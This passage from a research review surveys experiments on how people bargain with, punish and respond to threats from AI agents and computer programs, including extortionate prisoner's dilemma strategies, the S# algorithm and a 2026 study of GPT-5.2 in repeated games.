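Two other experiments suggest that people treat a machine worse even when there is a person behind it. In the larger one, *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Tahmineh Godazgar, Nico Mutzner and Taha Yasseri studied 2,234 people who bargained in groups of three over 12 points. Any two players could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing, or all three could agree. Each point was worth about £0.26 at the start of a round, and its value fell steadily to zero over two minutes. Groups stayed together for ten rounds.

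All the players were people, but the screen labelled some of them "AI". In groups with both labels, players labelled "AI" earned an average of £0.725 per round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by those labelled "Human". Exclusion from agreements accounted for 29% of the gap, and smaller payoffs in the agreements that "AI" players joined accounted for the rest. A gap of £0.117 remained even when all three players agreed.

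Some groups read that the AI players might be autonomous agents, and others read that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI. If people cared mainly about whether a person stood to gain, the gap should have been smaller with delegation. The gap was £0.148 with delegation and £0.160 with autonomous agents, and the difference was far from statistically significant.

However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. Its 95% confidence interval extends to a reduction of £0.084, about half of the gap. Whether the AI was autonomous or a delegate may also have affected opening offers. Players labelled "Human" offered an AI 0.93 points less than they offered a human when the AI was autonomous, and 0.68 points less when it was a delegate, though Godazgar and colleagues did not test the difference between these two figures.

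The other experiment, *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), from the Universitat Jaume I in Spain, used the prisoner's dilemma to compare human partners with an artificial agent that played like a human and on a human's behalf. People cooperated equally often with both in one-shot games, but less often with the agent in repeated games. They were also more likely to defect against the agent while expecting it to cooperate, as in Karpus and colleagues' experiments.

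### Can the results be reconciled?

The Jaume I experiment by Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues conflicts less with von Schenk and colleagues' results than it appears to. Both studies found that people treat a machine with a human beneficiary worse than they treat a human partner. The Jaume I experiment compared only these two cases, so it could not measure how much worse people would have treated a machine that earned money for nobody. People might have treated the machine much better because it had a beneficiary, but still worse than a human.

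The three-player experiment is harder to reconcile because it compared two descriptions of the AI directly. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that neither description stated who would receive the AI's money, whereas von Schenk and colleagues told most of their participants where it went. Participants in the three-player experiment had to infer that a player who delegated would also collect the earnings, and some may have assumed that an autonomous agent had an owner who would receive the money. Participants in the bargaining experiment also read about delegation before they started, while the label "AI" stayed on the screen throughout.

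The type of decision probably matters too. A dictator only has to decide how much she cares about the other side, whereas a bargainer also has to guess what the other side will accept. Fu and colleagues' results support this explanation, because their human proposers offered 41.7 points to people, 38.2 to the AI and 38.3 to the AI with a possible human beneficiary. Responders under the same payment rule reacted strongly to the beneficiary, so the rule was not too obscure to notice.

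But strategic caution does not explain why people at Jaume I exploited an agent that they expected to cooperate. People may feel less obliged to return a favour that comes through a machine, even if a person loses as a result. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) similarly suggests that people may see a cooperative machine as less entitled to good treatment in return. Von Schenk and colleagues raise the possibility that people feel more distant from someone they deal with through a machine.

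Neither experiment let players pay to reduce someone else's earnings. Players who leave an AI out of an agreement can reduce its earnings, but they may gain by doing so. The results are therefore evidence that people treat machines worse than they treat other people, but only indirect evidence about costly punishment.

### Is punishing a machine satisfying?

People may punish because it feels like justice, regardless of who bears the loss. Eng and Yam studied this in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, using experiments about machines that make morally important decisions, such as which patients to treat first or which employees to dismiss. Participants considered machines capable of wrongdoing and punished them for it, but felt less satisfied that justice had been done than when they punished a human. Two further studies replicated only some of the findings, so the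 pattern is still uncertain.

Eng and Yam tested two possible reasons. One is that punishment is meant to make a wrongdoer suffer, which a machine presumably can't do. The other is that punishment is meant to tell a wrongdoer that what it did was wrong, and people may doubt that a machine understands this. Neither reason depends on who receives the machine's money. If a person receives it, a fine could cost that person money without satisfying the punisher, particularly if the person did nothing wrong.

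Less satisfaction may not lead to fewer fines, because people decide whether to punish before they find out how it feels. Satisfaction may matter more in repeated games, where someone who gets little from the first fine can stop paying for more. Fu and colleagues also found that people who had bargained with an AI were less angry and disappointed than those who had bargained with a person, so the wish to punish may be weaker from the start.

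It is also unclear what people want to achieve by punishing a machine. In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) note that there is increasing evidence that the public will blame an AI itself for harm, but very little research on how people expect it to be punished. If fining the machine leaves people dissatisfied, they may look for someone else to punish. Eng and Yam ran a supplementary study on whether people take out this frustration on innocent bystanders.

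## Do people pay to punish AI agents?

Some people pay to punish machines, though it may be less satisfying than punishing a person. The oldest evidence comes from ultimatum games in which responders rejected offers.

### Rejecting a computer's offer

Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, asked responders for the smallest offer they would accept. They were willing to accept less when a random device had set the offer than when a proposer who stood to gain had chosen it. The other player kept the rest of the money either way, so responders seem to have reacted to the proposer's choice as well as to the split.

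In Sanfey et al., the computer both made the offer and replaced the person who would receive the rest of the money, so the experiment changed two things at once. Volunteers rejected low offers more often when they came from people (p = 0.02 for $1 and p = 0.003 for $2). But each of the 19 volunteers saw only two offers of each size from each source, and the chi-squared test the researchers used normally treats all 38 resulting decisions as independent. The p-values therefore probably overstate the certainty.

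In the brain scans, the anterior insula, a region often active in anger and disgust, also responded more strongly to unfair offers from people than to identical offers from the computer. It was more active before volunteers rejected an unfair human offer than before they accepted one. This fits the idea that anger drives rejection, though the region also responds to pain, hunger and thirst.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Money talks*, repeated the comparison with 28 people and told them that a program generated the computer's offers at random. When offered an unfair 20% of the total, responders rejected 60% of the offers from people and 34% of those from the computer. The unfair offers were either small (¥4 to ¥6) or large (¥400 to ¥600, about $64 to $96). Averaged over both kinds of proposer, responders rejected 56% of the small offers and 38% of the large ones, so they punished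 less when rejecting an offer cost them more money.

The difference between people and computers is less clear in other experiments. Responders in *Gut feelings and the reaction to perceived inequity* also rejected more unfair offers from people than from computers (p = 0.04). When the researchers reanalysed the data with a method better suited to repeated yes-or-no decisions, responders still rejected offers from people more often overall, but the gap was not significantly larger for unfair offers than for fair ones.

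The table also includes three experiments with smaller gaps. In *There's Something about a Fair Split*, a computer sometimes made the choice instead of the human proposer. Rates can be compared only within a row, because the experiments used different offers.

| Experiment | Offers counted | Rejected when a person chose | Rejected when a machine chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 20% of the total | 60% | 34% |
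| *There's Something about a Fair Split* | 20% of the total | 33.2% | 30.5% |
| *Agency matters!* | All, fair and unfair | 48% | 47% |
| Fu and colleagues | Below half of the total | 14.7% | 14.0% |

Responders may be more willing to punish a person than a computer for mistreating a passive third player, a difference that the average in *Agency matters!* may hide. When a split was fair to the responder but unfair to the third player, the median acceptance rate was 67% for computer offers and 52% for human ones.

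Fu and colleagues expected people to reject GPT-5.4's unfair offers more often than other people's, but found no difference, even after accounting for the size of the offers. All 18 rejections of the AI's unfair offers were costly, compared with 11 of the 15 rejections of human offers (p = 0.033). The numbers are small, but this suggests that rejections of the AI were at least as likely to be punishment as rejections of people.

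Fu and colleagues also describe a repeated ultimatum game by Borthakur and colleagues (2025), in which people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from humans. So the older finding that people are more lenient towards computers may not carry over to modern AI. One possible reason is that people see a language model, unlike a random number generator, as choosing its offer.

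### What the rejections show about intentions

Zhou and colleagues' responders rejected a third of the computer's unfair offers. Resentment of unkind intentions can't easily explain this, because the offers were random. Nor can dislike of getting less than another person, because the computer's share presumably went to nobody.

The drop from 60% to 34% is also an unreliable measure of how much intentions matter. Responders may be less willing to reject a random computer offer because nobody was unkind to them, or because they think nobody else will lose money.

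*There's Something about a Fair Split* comes closer to isolating intentions, because it had a computer take over the choice from human proposers. This reduced rejections by only 2.7 percentage points on average. The alternative to the unfair offer had a much larger effect. Responders rejected 47.3% of 8:2 splits when the alternative was a fair split, but 18.6% when the alternative was even worse for them. The effect of the computer's involvement also depended on the alternative. People therefore seem to judge an offer partly by what the proposer could have offered instead, so experimenters have to tell them what options a machine had.

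Other researchers have tested whether people reject offers only to express their feelings. In an impunity game, a responder who rejects an offer loses her share but the proposer keeps his. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* reports that people rejected 33.3% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5% in the impunity game. Most people who reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game apparently want the proposer to lose something.

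Rejecting an offer from a computer with no beneficiary is much like rejecting one in an impunity game, since the responder gives up money and no other player loses any. Yet the rejection rate in Zhou and colleagues' experiment was about five times as high as in this impunity game. Their responders may have carried over a habit from the human rounds, which alternated with the computer rounds, or treated the computer as if it could lose money. But rejection rates in impunity games vary a lot between experiments. In Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues' experiment, about 40% of people rejected unfair offers.

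### Fining players labelled as machines

Responders in the ultimatum game can punish only by rejecting an offer. Makovi and colleagues let people pay to impose a separate fine in their public goods game. All the players were human, but players in some groups believed that the other three members were machines.

The experiment had five conditions. In the baseline, players saw only the group's total, and in the feedback condition they saw each member's contribution. The other three conditions added a choice after each round. Players could reward other members in one, punish them in another, and do either in the third. Each reward cost the giver 4 tokens and gave the recipient 12, and each fine cost the punisher 4 tokens and took 12 from the target. A token was worth half a cent, so imposing a fine cost 2 cents.

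The table shows how often players used these options and the gap in contributions between groups with the two labels. It gives each gap as a 95% confidence interval in tokens per round. Each player could contribute up to 20 tokens per round.

| Condition | People | Rewarded: "human" / "machine" | Punished: "human" / "machine" | Gap in contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 684 | – | – | 2.4 to 4.0 |
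| Feedback | 328 | – | – | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Reward | 328 | 73% / 47% | – | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Punishment | 324 | – | 2% / about 4% | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Both | 324 | 46% / 31% | 3% / about 4% | −1.5 to 2.3 |

People rewarded supposed machines much less often than supposed humans, but punished the machines at least as often. In the punishment condition, groups with the "human" label punished about 5 times over the whole game and groups with the "machine" label about 10 times, out of 240 opportunities per group.

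This is some of the most direct evidence on whether people pay to punish machines, and it is weak. Makovi and colleagues could not test the difference between 2% and 4%, because punishment was so rare that their statistical model failed to converge. With about 40 groups for each label, a few angry players could have produced the difference. Groups with the "machine" label also contributed less, so their members had more free-riding to punish. The researchers did not report how often players fined someone who had contributed a given amount, which we would need to know to compare harshness.

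Even rare fines can change behaviour if people fear them, because a single fine cancels the 12 tokens that a player gains by contributing nothing. Makovi and colleagues found that players contributed more when others could punish them. The increase was about the same under both labels, so the machine penalty remained. Punishment barely raised earnings. Across both labels, the average bonus was $3.05 with punishment, $2.95 with feedback alone and $4.21 with rewards, each of which creates 8 tokens.

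### Why punishments and rewards worked together

When players could both reward and punish, Makovi and colleagues no longer found a credible gap in contributions between the human-labelled and machine-labelled groups. Contributions in the machine-labelled groups were 1.8 tokens higher than when players had only one of the two options (p = 0.025). In the human-labelled groups they were 1 token lower, which could easily be chance (p = 0.170). That drop accounts for more than a third of the narrowing of the gap.

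The confidence intervals for the punishment condition and the combined condition overlap, so the gap may have shrunk rather than disappeared. It probably did shrink, because the two changes differ by 2.8 tokens, with a standard error of roughly 1.1 inferred from the reported p-values.

Makovi and colleagues looked for an explanation in how players reacted to rewards. Players who received none raised their next contribution by a token or two under either label. Those who received two or three behaved differently depending on whom they thought they were playing with:

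- With supposed humans, they kept contributing about the same amount.
- With supposed machines and no possibility of punishment, they contributed less in the next round, as if testing whether they could earn the same rewards for less.
- With supposed machines that could also punish, they stopped doing this.

On this account, people test a machine's limits more readily than a person's, but stop when they could be fined. If so, the threat of a fine was enough to deter them, since players hardly ever imposed one.

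The researchers call this explanation exploratory. They had not predicted that the combination would be special, and they chose the statistical test after seeing the pattern. The test (p = 0.022) covers only players who had just received more than one reward. The experiment also used a single price for fines and rewards, so it didn't test whether a weaker or more expensive fine would have the same effect.

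### Does punishing a bot earn trust?

People may also punish to impress others. Jillian Jordan and colleagues (2016) proposed that outsiders who pay to punish a human wrongdoer signal that they are trustworthy. Punishing a bot sends the same signal only if observers think bots should be punished.

*Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 7,917 people in a small artificial society. Helpers could be generous to beneficiaries, punishers could penalise helpers who were not, and trustors then decided how far to trust the others. Bots played some of the roles.

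Trustors treated machines, and people who dealt with machines, differently from people in purely human interactions. Helpers and punishers tended to gain more trust by following a norm when trustors thought it was widely shared. A person who punishes an ungenerous bot can therefore expect to gain trust mainly from observers who think most people would approve. Telling trustors that people agreed about helping reduced the unequal treatment under some conditions, so the trust gained by punishing a bot may change as norms about machines develop.

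### Who pays when a person acts through an AI?

In many real cases, there is a person to punish as well as a machine. After a self-driving car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, residents attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with the accident. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, give this as a possible example of what John Danaher calls the "retribution gap", where people want to punish someone for harm a machine caused but have no suitable target.

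Their own experiment tested whether people can escape punishment by delegating to a machine. At a German university, 149 participants solved ten logic puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. The delegate was another person in one treatment and an algorithm in the other. The researchers programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room and showed participants how well the possible delegates had performed.

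The participants whose bonus was at stake could raise or lower the decision-maker's payment by up to 40 units, worth €4. They stated their adjustments in advance for each possible decision and result. Feier and colleagues mention no cost for making these adjustments, so this was not costly punishment.

| Delegate available | Result | Average adjustment: own work | Average adjustment: delegated | p |
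|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Success | +20.28 | +20.94 | 0.720 |
| Person | Failure | +7.29 | +8.26 | 0.559 |
| Algorithm | Success | +23.78 | +27.00 | 0.106 |
| Algorithm | Failure | +8.53 | +12.96 | 0.041 |

After a failure, people who had delegated to the algorithm did significantly better than those who had relied on their own work, but people who had delegated to another person did not. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines can help people evade punishment. However, the average outcome was always a reward, so the failed delegators mostly lost part of a bonus.

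The evidence for a difference between machine and human delegates is also weaker than it looks. Delegating after a failure was worth 4.43 units with the algorithm and 0.97 with a person, a difference of 3.46. Feier and colleagues did not report a test of this difference, but the p-values in the table imply a standard error of about 2.7, which is too large to rule out chance. Participants didn't seem to expect an advantage either, since the shares who delegated to the algorithm (56%) and to a person (46%) did not differ significantly (p = 0.28).

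In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) ran a larger experiment in which punishment did cost money. In the first stage, people and GPT-4 wrote advice for or against a selfish choice. In the second, 60 decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 with 40 going to a charity. Some had read advice from a person or the AI, and others had read none.

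A representative sample of 633 Americans then evaluated these choices. They knew what the advice recommended and who wrote it, but did not read it. Each had 70 points and could spend up to 20 to punish a decision-maker, who lost 3 points for each point spent.

| Advice before the selfish choice | Points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| Be selfish, from a person | 4.35 |
| Be selfish, from the AI | 4.33 |
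| Be generous, from a person | 6.21 |
| Be generous, from the AI | 6.03 |

Selfish advice protected the decision-maker a little, and ignoring generous advice made things slightly worse for them, but it made no detectable difference whether the advice came from an AI or a human. This null result is more informative than most because the 95% confidence intervals rule out differences of more than half a point between the two sources. Each evaluator also judged both AI and human advice in turn, which should have made it easier to detect any reluctance to accept "the AI told me to" as an excuse.

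Selfishness was still more profitable than generosity after punishment. Without advice, a selfish decision-maker kept about 84 points on average and a generous one kept about 54. Some evaluators also punished generous people, and punished them slightly more if they had ignored human advice to be selfish. Part of the effect of advice may therefore be a mild penalty for ignoring it.

Evaluators did distinguish between human and AI advice when Leib and colleagues asked about responsibility. On a scale where 0 puts all the responsibility on the decision-maker and 50 splits it equally with the adviser, following selfish advice scored 37.8 if a person had written it and 35.7 if the AI had. Evaluators apparently found it slightly easier to blame a human adviser. The gap may have been too small to affect what they were willing to pay, or they may have focused on the decision-maker because they couldn't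 fine the adviser.

The two experiments involve different kinds of wrongdoing. Leib and colleagues' decision-makers chose to be selfish after receiving advice, while Feier and colleagues' participants delegated a task and the delegate made a mistake. People might reasonably excuse someone for a machine's error but not for a selfish choice that a machine recommended. But the evidence for leniency towards people who delegate is so uncertain that there may be no real difference to explain.

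### Which motives fit the evidence?

Players in Makovi and colleagues' experiment can't have fined others mainly to impress people. Those in groups with the "machine" label believed that no other group member was human, so they had nobody in the group to impress, yet they seem to have punished at least as much as players who thought they were among people. They may have felt safer punishing, because a machine presumably wouldn't resent it.

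Deterrence is a more plausible motive there. A player gets back 0.4 tokens for every token that another member contributes, so a fine of 4 tokens pays for itself if it makes the target contribute 10 more tokens over the remaining rounds. But to fine a program for this reason, the player has to believe that it responds to fines, and the instructions described the machines only as computer programs that make decisions.

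Deterrence can't explain why people reject a random computer offer, because nothing they do will affect the next one. It may explain some rejections of modern AI, since participants in the experiment by Treiman, Ho and Kool gave up money to teach an AI to be fair. Leib and colleagues' evaluators had no such reason, because they punished decision-makers who had already made their only choice. The decision-makers had not harmed the evaluators personally either, so the punishment looks more like disapproval than deterrence or personal revenge.

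Retaliation fits the ultimatum results better. Responders tend to reject unfair splits more often when a person chose them, and they rarely reject if the proposer will keep his money anyway. Retaliation is also consistent with Fu and colleagues' finding that responders were reluctant to reject the AI's offers when a bystander might lose.

Fines in the last round of a game would help to separate retaliation from deterrence, because they can't change anyone's later behaviour. Makovi and colleagues told players that the game could last up to 40 rounds and stopped it after 20. This kept players from changing their behaviour as the end approached, but it also means the experiment can't show whether they would still have paid to punish a machine when they had nothing to gain from it.

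## How do people respond to threats and punishment from AI agents?

There is little direct evidence on this question. No AI pays to fine a person in any of the experiments below, and none of them compares an AI that makes threats with an otherwise identical AI that makes none. The public goods experiment by Makovi and colleagues comes closest to testing fines from a machine. In it, the possibility of fines from supposed machines was enough to raise contributions.

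The remaining evidence is about machines that stop cooperating when their partner stops. Some follow a hidden rule that leaves the partner a small share of the gains. Others can also send messages saying what they will do if the partner defects.

Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma always earns a player more in the current round than cooperating, so these machines give up nothing in that round when they punish a defection by defecting. This makes their threat to punish much easier to believe than a threat to reject a split or to destroy both players' payoffs.

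### How a program can extort its partner

Game theorists had generally assumed that no simple strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma could secure an unfair share of the rewards. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that such strategies exist. They need to remember only the previous round. In the notation of *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), an extortionate strategy guarantees that

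own payoff − *P* = χ × (partner's payoff − *P*)

where *P* is what each player gets when both defect, the payoffs are averages over a long game, and χ (chi) is greater than 1. A player's surplus is the amount she earns above *P*. If χ is 3, the extorter's surplus is always three times the partner's.

Most of the experiments use the same payoffs, or multiples of them. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The table shows a strategy with a χ of 3 for this game.

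| Last round | Payoffs (extorter, partner) | Chance that the extorter cooperates next | Change from its last move | Extorter's surplus − 3 × partner's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 9/13 | 9/13 − 1 = −4/13 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the partner defected | 0, 5 | 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the extorter defected | 5, 0 | 7/13 | 7/13 − 0 = 7/13 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

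The fourth column counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. In every row, the last column is 13 times the fourth. Over a long game, the increases and decreases in the fourth column must cancel out, because the extorter's probability of cooperating has to stay between 0 and 1. The last column must therefore also average zero, which means that the extorter's surplus is three times the partner's. The partner can't change this ratio, because the argument holds however she plays.

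She can only change the amounts. Suppose she always cooperates, and let *q* be the share of rounds in which the extorter cooperates too. Then *q* = (9/13)*q* + (7/13)(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 7/11. She earns 3 in those rounds and nothing in the others, so

- her average payoff is 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91
- the extorter's is 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73.

If she always defects, the extorter does too after the first round at most, and each of them gets 1.

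A player facing an extorter is in much the same position as a responder in the ultimatum game who is offered a quarter of the money. Cooperating gives her 0.91 of a joint surplus of 3.64 over mutual defection, and she can protest only by making both players poorer. Each point she gives up takes three from the extorter, the usual ratio for fines in a public goods game. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, where α measures her dislike of earning less than the other player, she prefers mutual defection if 21/11 − α × 20/11 is less than 1, which happens when α exceeds 1/2. But if she thinks the extorter is a machine whose points belong to nobody, she should cooperate whatever her α.

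Press and Dyson saw one reason for the partner to refuse anyway, the hope that the extorter will settle for less. A program that never changes its rule won't do that. Dyson described the winning strategy as "go to lunch", according to the introduction to Edge's *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"*, which would leave the extorter unable to respond to pressure.

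Extortion in this sense is an unspoken threat. The partner has to work out from a series of partly random moves that the extorter always answers defection with defection, and that cooperating earns a slightly higher score.

### Programs that extorted people

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 first-year biology students in Germany each play 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The payoffs were a tenth of those above, in euros. Two programs were extortionate, one with a χ of 3 and a milder one with a χ of 1.5. The other two were generous. They always cooperated after the student had cooperated, and sometimes cooperated even after a defection. Against any of the four, a student would earn the most by always cooperating.

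The students did not know that they were playing with a program. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, reports that the instructions said only that they were "matched with an opponent with whom they will interact for many rounds". Six students took part in each session, so many probably assumed that their opponent was one of the others in the room. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to extortion from an opponent they may well have believed was human.

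Students resisted extortion, cooperating in 34.2% of rounds with the extortionate programs and 67.7% with the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of those who faced the extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those who faced the generous programs. The extortionate programs earned more than their human opponents, as the theory guarantees, but less than the generous programs did. The stronger extorter earned 19.2 cents per round, about half of the 37 cents it would have earned from a fully cooperative student, while the two generous programs earned 23.5 and 23.7 cents.

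Hilbe and colleagues interpret the students' resistance as costly punishment. When students cooperated 10 percentage points less with the stronger extorter, they lost 1.1 cents per round and the program lost 2.9 cents, close to the theory's three-to-one ratio. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

However, a habit of copying could produce the same pattern. Students cooperated 81.1% of the time when the opponent had just cooperated and 22.0% when it had just defected. An extorter defects often, so a student who returned each move would cooperate less with it, without meaning to punish anyone or knowing what this cost. A related objection is that 60 rounds were too few for students to learn what paid best. Hilbe and colleagues reply that the generous programs were just as complex. But copying a generous program leads straight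 to mutual cooperation, while copying an extorter leads away from it, so students had more to unlearn when they faced extortion.

### What changed when people knew

*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students at Zhejiang University, using the stronger extorter and the stronger generous program. This time, half of the students played 60 rounds and half played 500. Within each group, half read that they would play with "a fixed computer program" and half read only that they would play with "a fixed opponent". Everyone had pen and paper to record the moves.

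| Rounds | Description of the opponent | Program that earned more | Cooperation with the extorter over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Fixed opponent | Generous | No clear trend |
| 60 | Fixed computer program | No significant difference | No clear trend |
| 500 | Fixed opponent | Generous | Fell |
| 500 | Fixed computer program | Extortionate | Rose |

Extortion earned more than generosity only when students knew about the program and had 500 rounds to learn how it played. In that condition, their cooperation with the extorter rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. The extorter averaged 2.94 points a round overall, but in the last 60 rounds it averaged more than the 3 points a round that constant mutual cooperation would have earned.

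These students cooperated about equally often with the extortionate program (68%) and the generous one (65%), but those who faced extortion earned about 40% less. The programs enforce a linear relation between the two players' scores, so an average of 2.94 points per round for the extortionate program means about 1.65 for its partner, while an average of 2.26 for the generous program means about 2.75 for its partner.

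When students read only about a "fixed opponent", the extorter did worse with more time, so experience alone doesn't explain why people gave in. The description also mattered. "A fixed opponent" might suggest only that the opponent would stay the same person throughout. Students who knew about the program could conclude that no rival was receiving the money, which removes a reason to resent the unequal split. They could also conclude that the program would never relent, which removes the point of holding out. The first belief fits the effect of human beneficiaries on how people treat machines, and the second concerns the credibility of the threat. The description may have changed both beliefs at once, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

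People, like programs, can keep extorting a partner who resists, but they seem to need an incentive. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had 102 students play 49 rounds with each other rather than with a computer. In one treatment, one member of each pair could win a €10 bonus by finishing at least 10% ahead, and 10 of these 18 players did so. Many players who finished ahead behaved much like extorters, though they didn't strictly follow Press and Dyson's rule, and they did not become more cooperative when their partners fought back. Excluding the bonus, they earned less than the generous players in a control treatment. Without a bonus, a person who tries to extort has good reason to give up once the partner resists, while a fixed program continues.

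### An algorithm with a menu of threats

The extortionate programs could not explain themselves. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, built an algorithm called S# ("S sharp") that could. Before a game, it computes a set of strategies, which the researchers call experts, some of them fair and some of them bullying. It then repeats these steps:

- It works out which experts could earn at least as much as it currently thinks achievable.
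- Among these, it prefers experts whose plans match its partner's latest proposal.
- It follows one expert for several rounds, sending messages that reflect that expert's plan.
- It adjusts its idea of what is achievable according to what it has just earned.

S# and the human players chose their messages from the same fixed menu of 19. S# bases its messages on what it is about to do, so its actions usually match them. Many of the human players failed to keep some of their verbal commitments.

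Across three studies, 220 people played 472 games. In the last study, 66 people played three games, including Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, through an interface that hid whether their partner was a person or S#. Without messages, neither two people nor a person and S# cooperated often. Allowing messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation for both kinds of pair.

S# sent more messages that the researchers labelled "Hate" and "Threats" than people did, while people sent more praise, according to the 2017 preprint of *Cooperating with Machines*. Participants nevertheless rated S#'s messages about as useful as those from people, and many could not tell it from a human player.

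This shows that a machine can threaten people without ruining the relationship, at least when they don't know it is a machine. It doesn't show that the threats helped, because the researchers varied whether players could send messages, not which messages S# sent. Its proposals and promises may account for the whole benefit. The benefit might also shrink if people knew they were playing with a machine, as it did for the bots that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tested.

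### Talking with GPT-5.2

In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, 234 participants at two British universities played repeated games with no fixed end, either with GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, or with another participant. Those paired with GPT-5.2 knew that it was an AI and could write to it freely. The experiment ran between March and June 2026. The researchers describe it as, to their knowledge, the first controlled experiment in which people converse with an AI in natural language across such games.

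Everyone played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After each round, there was an 80% chance that the game would go on, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got 0. Participants were paid 8 pence per point for one randomly chosen game. The AI started each game with no memory of the earlier ones.

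In this game, a threat to stop cooperating should be enough to deter a defection. Suppose a participant believes that GPT-5.2 will cooperate until she defects and then defect for the rest of the game:

- If she always cooperates, she expects 30 points for five rounds, or 150.
- If she defects at once and keeps defecting, she gets 37 points and then 17 in each of four further expected rounds, or 105.
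- If the threat is a bluff and the AI cooperates regardless, defecting throughout earns her 37 points for five rounds, or 185.

She should therefore cooperate if she thinks there is more than a 35/80 (about 44%) chance that the threat is real. This threshold is the critical risk in Ellsberg's sense.

The four treatments differed by partner and by when players could chat. The last column gives the share of chats in which the partner threatened to punish a defection.

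| Partner | Chat | Participants | Participants' cooperation | Partner threatened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 54 | 49% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round of each game | 72 | 84% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 54 | 85% | 64.1% |
| Human | Before every round | 54 | 76% | 0% |

One conversation at the start of each game raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added almost nothing. The AI cooperated in the first round of about 90% or more of games in every treatment, so the difference came from the participants. The estimated share of participants whose strategy was to always defect fell from 40% without chat to around 5% or less with it.

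GPT-5.2 made threats in nearly every opening conversation and promises in 97.5% of them. In about half, it described tit-for-tat, the rule of copying the partner's last move. Participants may have cooperated because the AI warned them, because it promised to cooperate, or because the two had agreed on a plan. GPT-5.2 also played much like tit-for-tat in the treatment without chat, where it couldn't announce the rule, but this worked much less well. This suggests that telling people about a punishment in advance deters them better than leaving them to discover it.

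The two treatments in which people chatted with the AI took place in Lancaster, but the researchers ran out of participants there and held the other two in Birmingham. Differences between the students in the two cities are unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points, but they could contribute to the smaller gap between AI and human partners, which was 8.4 points (p = 0.051) and fell to 3 points in the last three games. People also had 120 seconds before each round to chat with the AI, to allow for its response time, but only 40 seconds to chat with another person.

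Still, people did not cooperate less with an AI that regularly threatened them than with a person who never threatened them. The October 2026 version of the paper bases this comparison on pairs of people the researchers recruited themselves, not on data from an earlier experiment.

### Who punished, and for how long

Cooperation broke down in 64% of games without chat and in 27% to 32% of games with it. The human nearly always defected first. Without chat, GPT-5.2 almost always responded by defecting, for an average of 2.4 rounds. In roughly 60% of cases, it was still defecting when the game ended. People punished less often (in 32% to 72% of cases, depending on the treatment) and for fewer rounds (0.5 to 1.5 on average).

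Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people are far more forgiving than the AI. The AI did punish for longer, but people had very few chances to punish an AI that defected first. The figures imply that about 243 games without chat broke down, and that the AI defected first in only one of them. Many of the participants whom the AI punished also seem to have defected in every round. A partner that plays tit-for-tat will keep defecting against someone like that until the game ends, even though it would cooperate again if they did.

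It is less clear how people reacted to being punished. Punishments were shorter in games with a chat before every round, averaging 0.85 rounds, which suggests that talking helped players restore cooperation. But the experiment did not vary how harshly the AI punished, so it can't show whether longer punishments made people more obedient or more resentful.

When people could talk with the AI before every round, an estimated 40% followed a strategy of always cooperating, compared with 15% of those who talked with another person. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy between people, at 40%, and was absent with the AI. These differences may only reflect how rarely the AI defected, rather than people submitting to it. Always cooperating and tit-for-tat produce the same moves until the partner defects, and only 16% of the rounds in the AI treatment came after a defection by either player.

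### How often GPT-5.2 meant it

According to the paper's abstract, participants carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. This figure comes from the treatment with a chat before every round, which had 108 cases where a player made a threat just after their partner had defected. The player then defected too in 50% of these cases.

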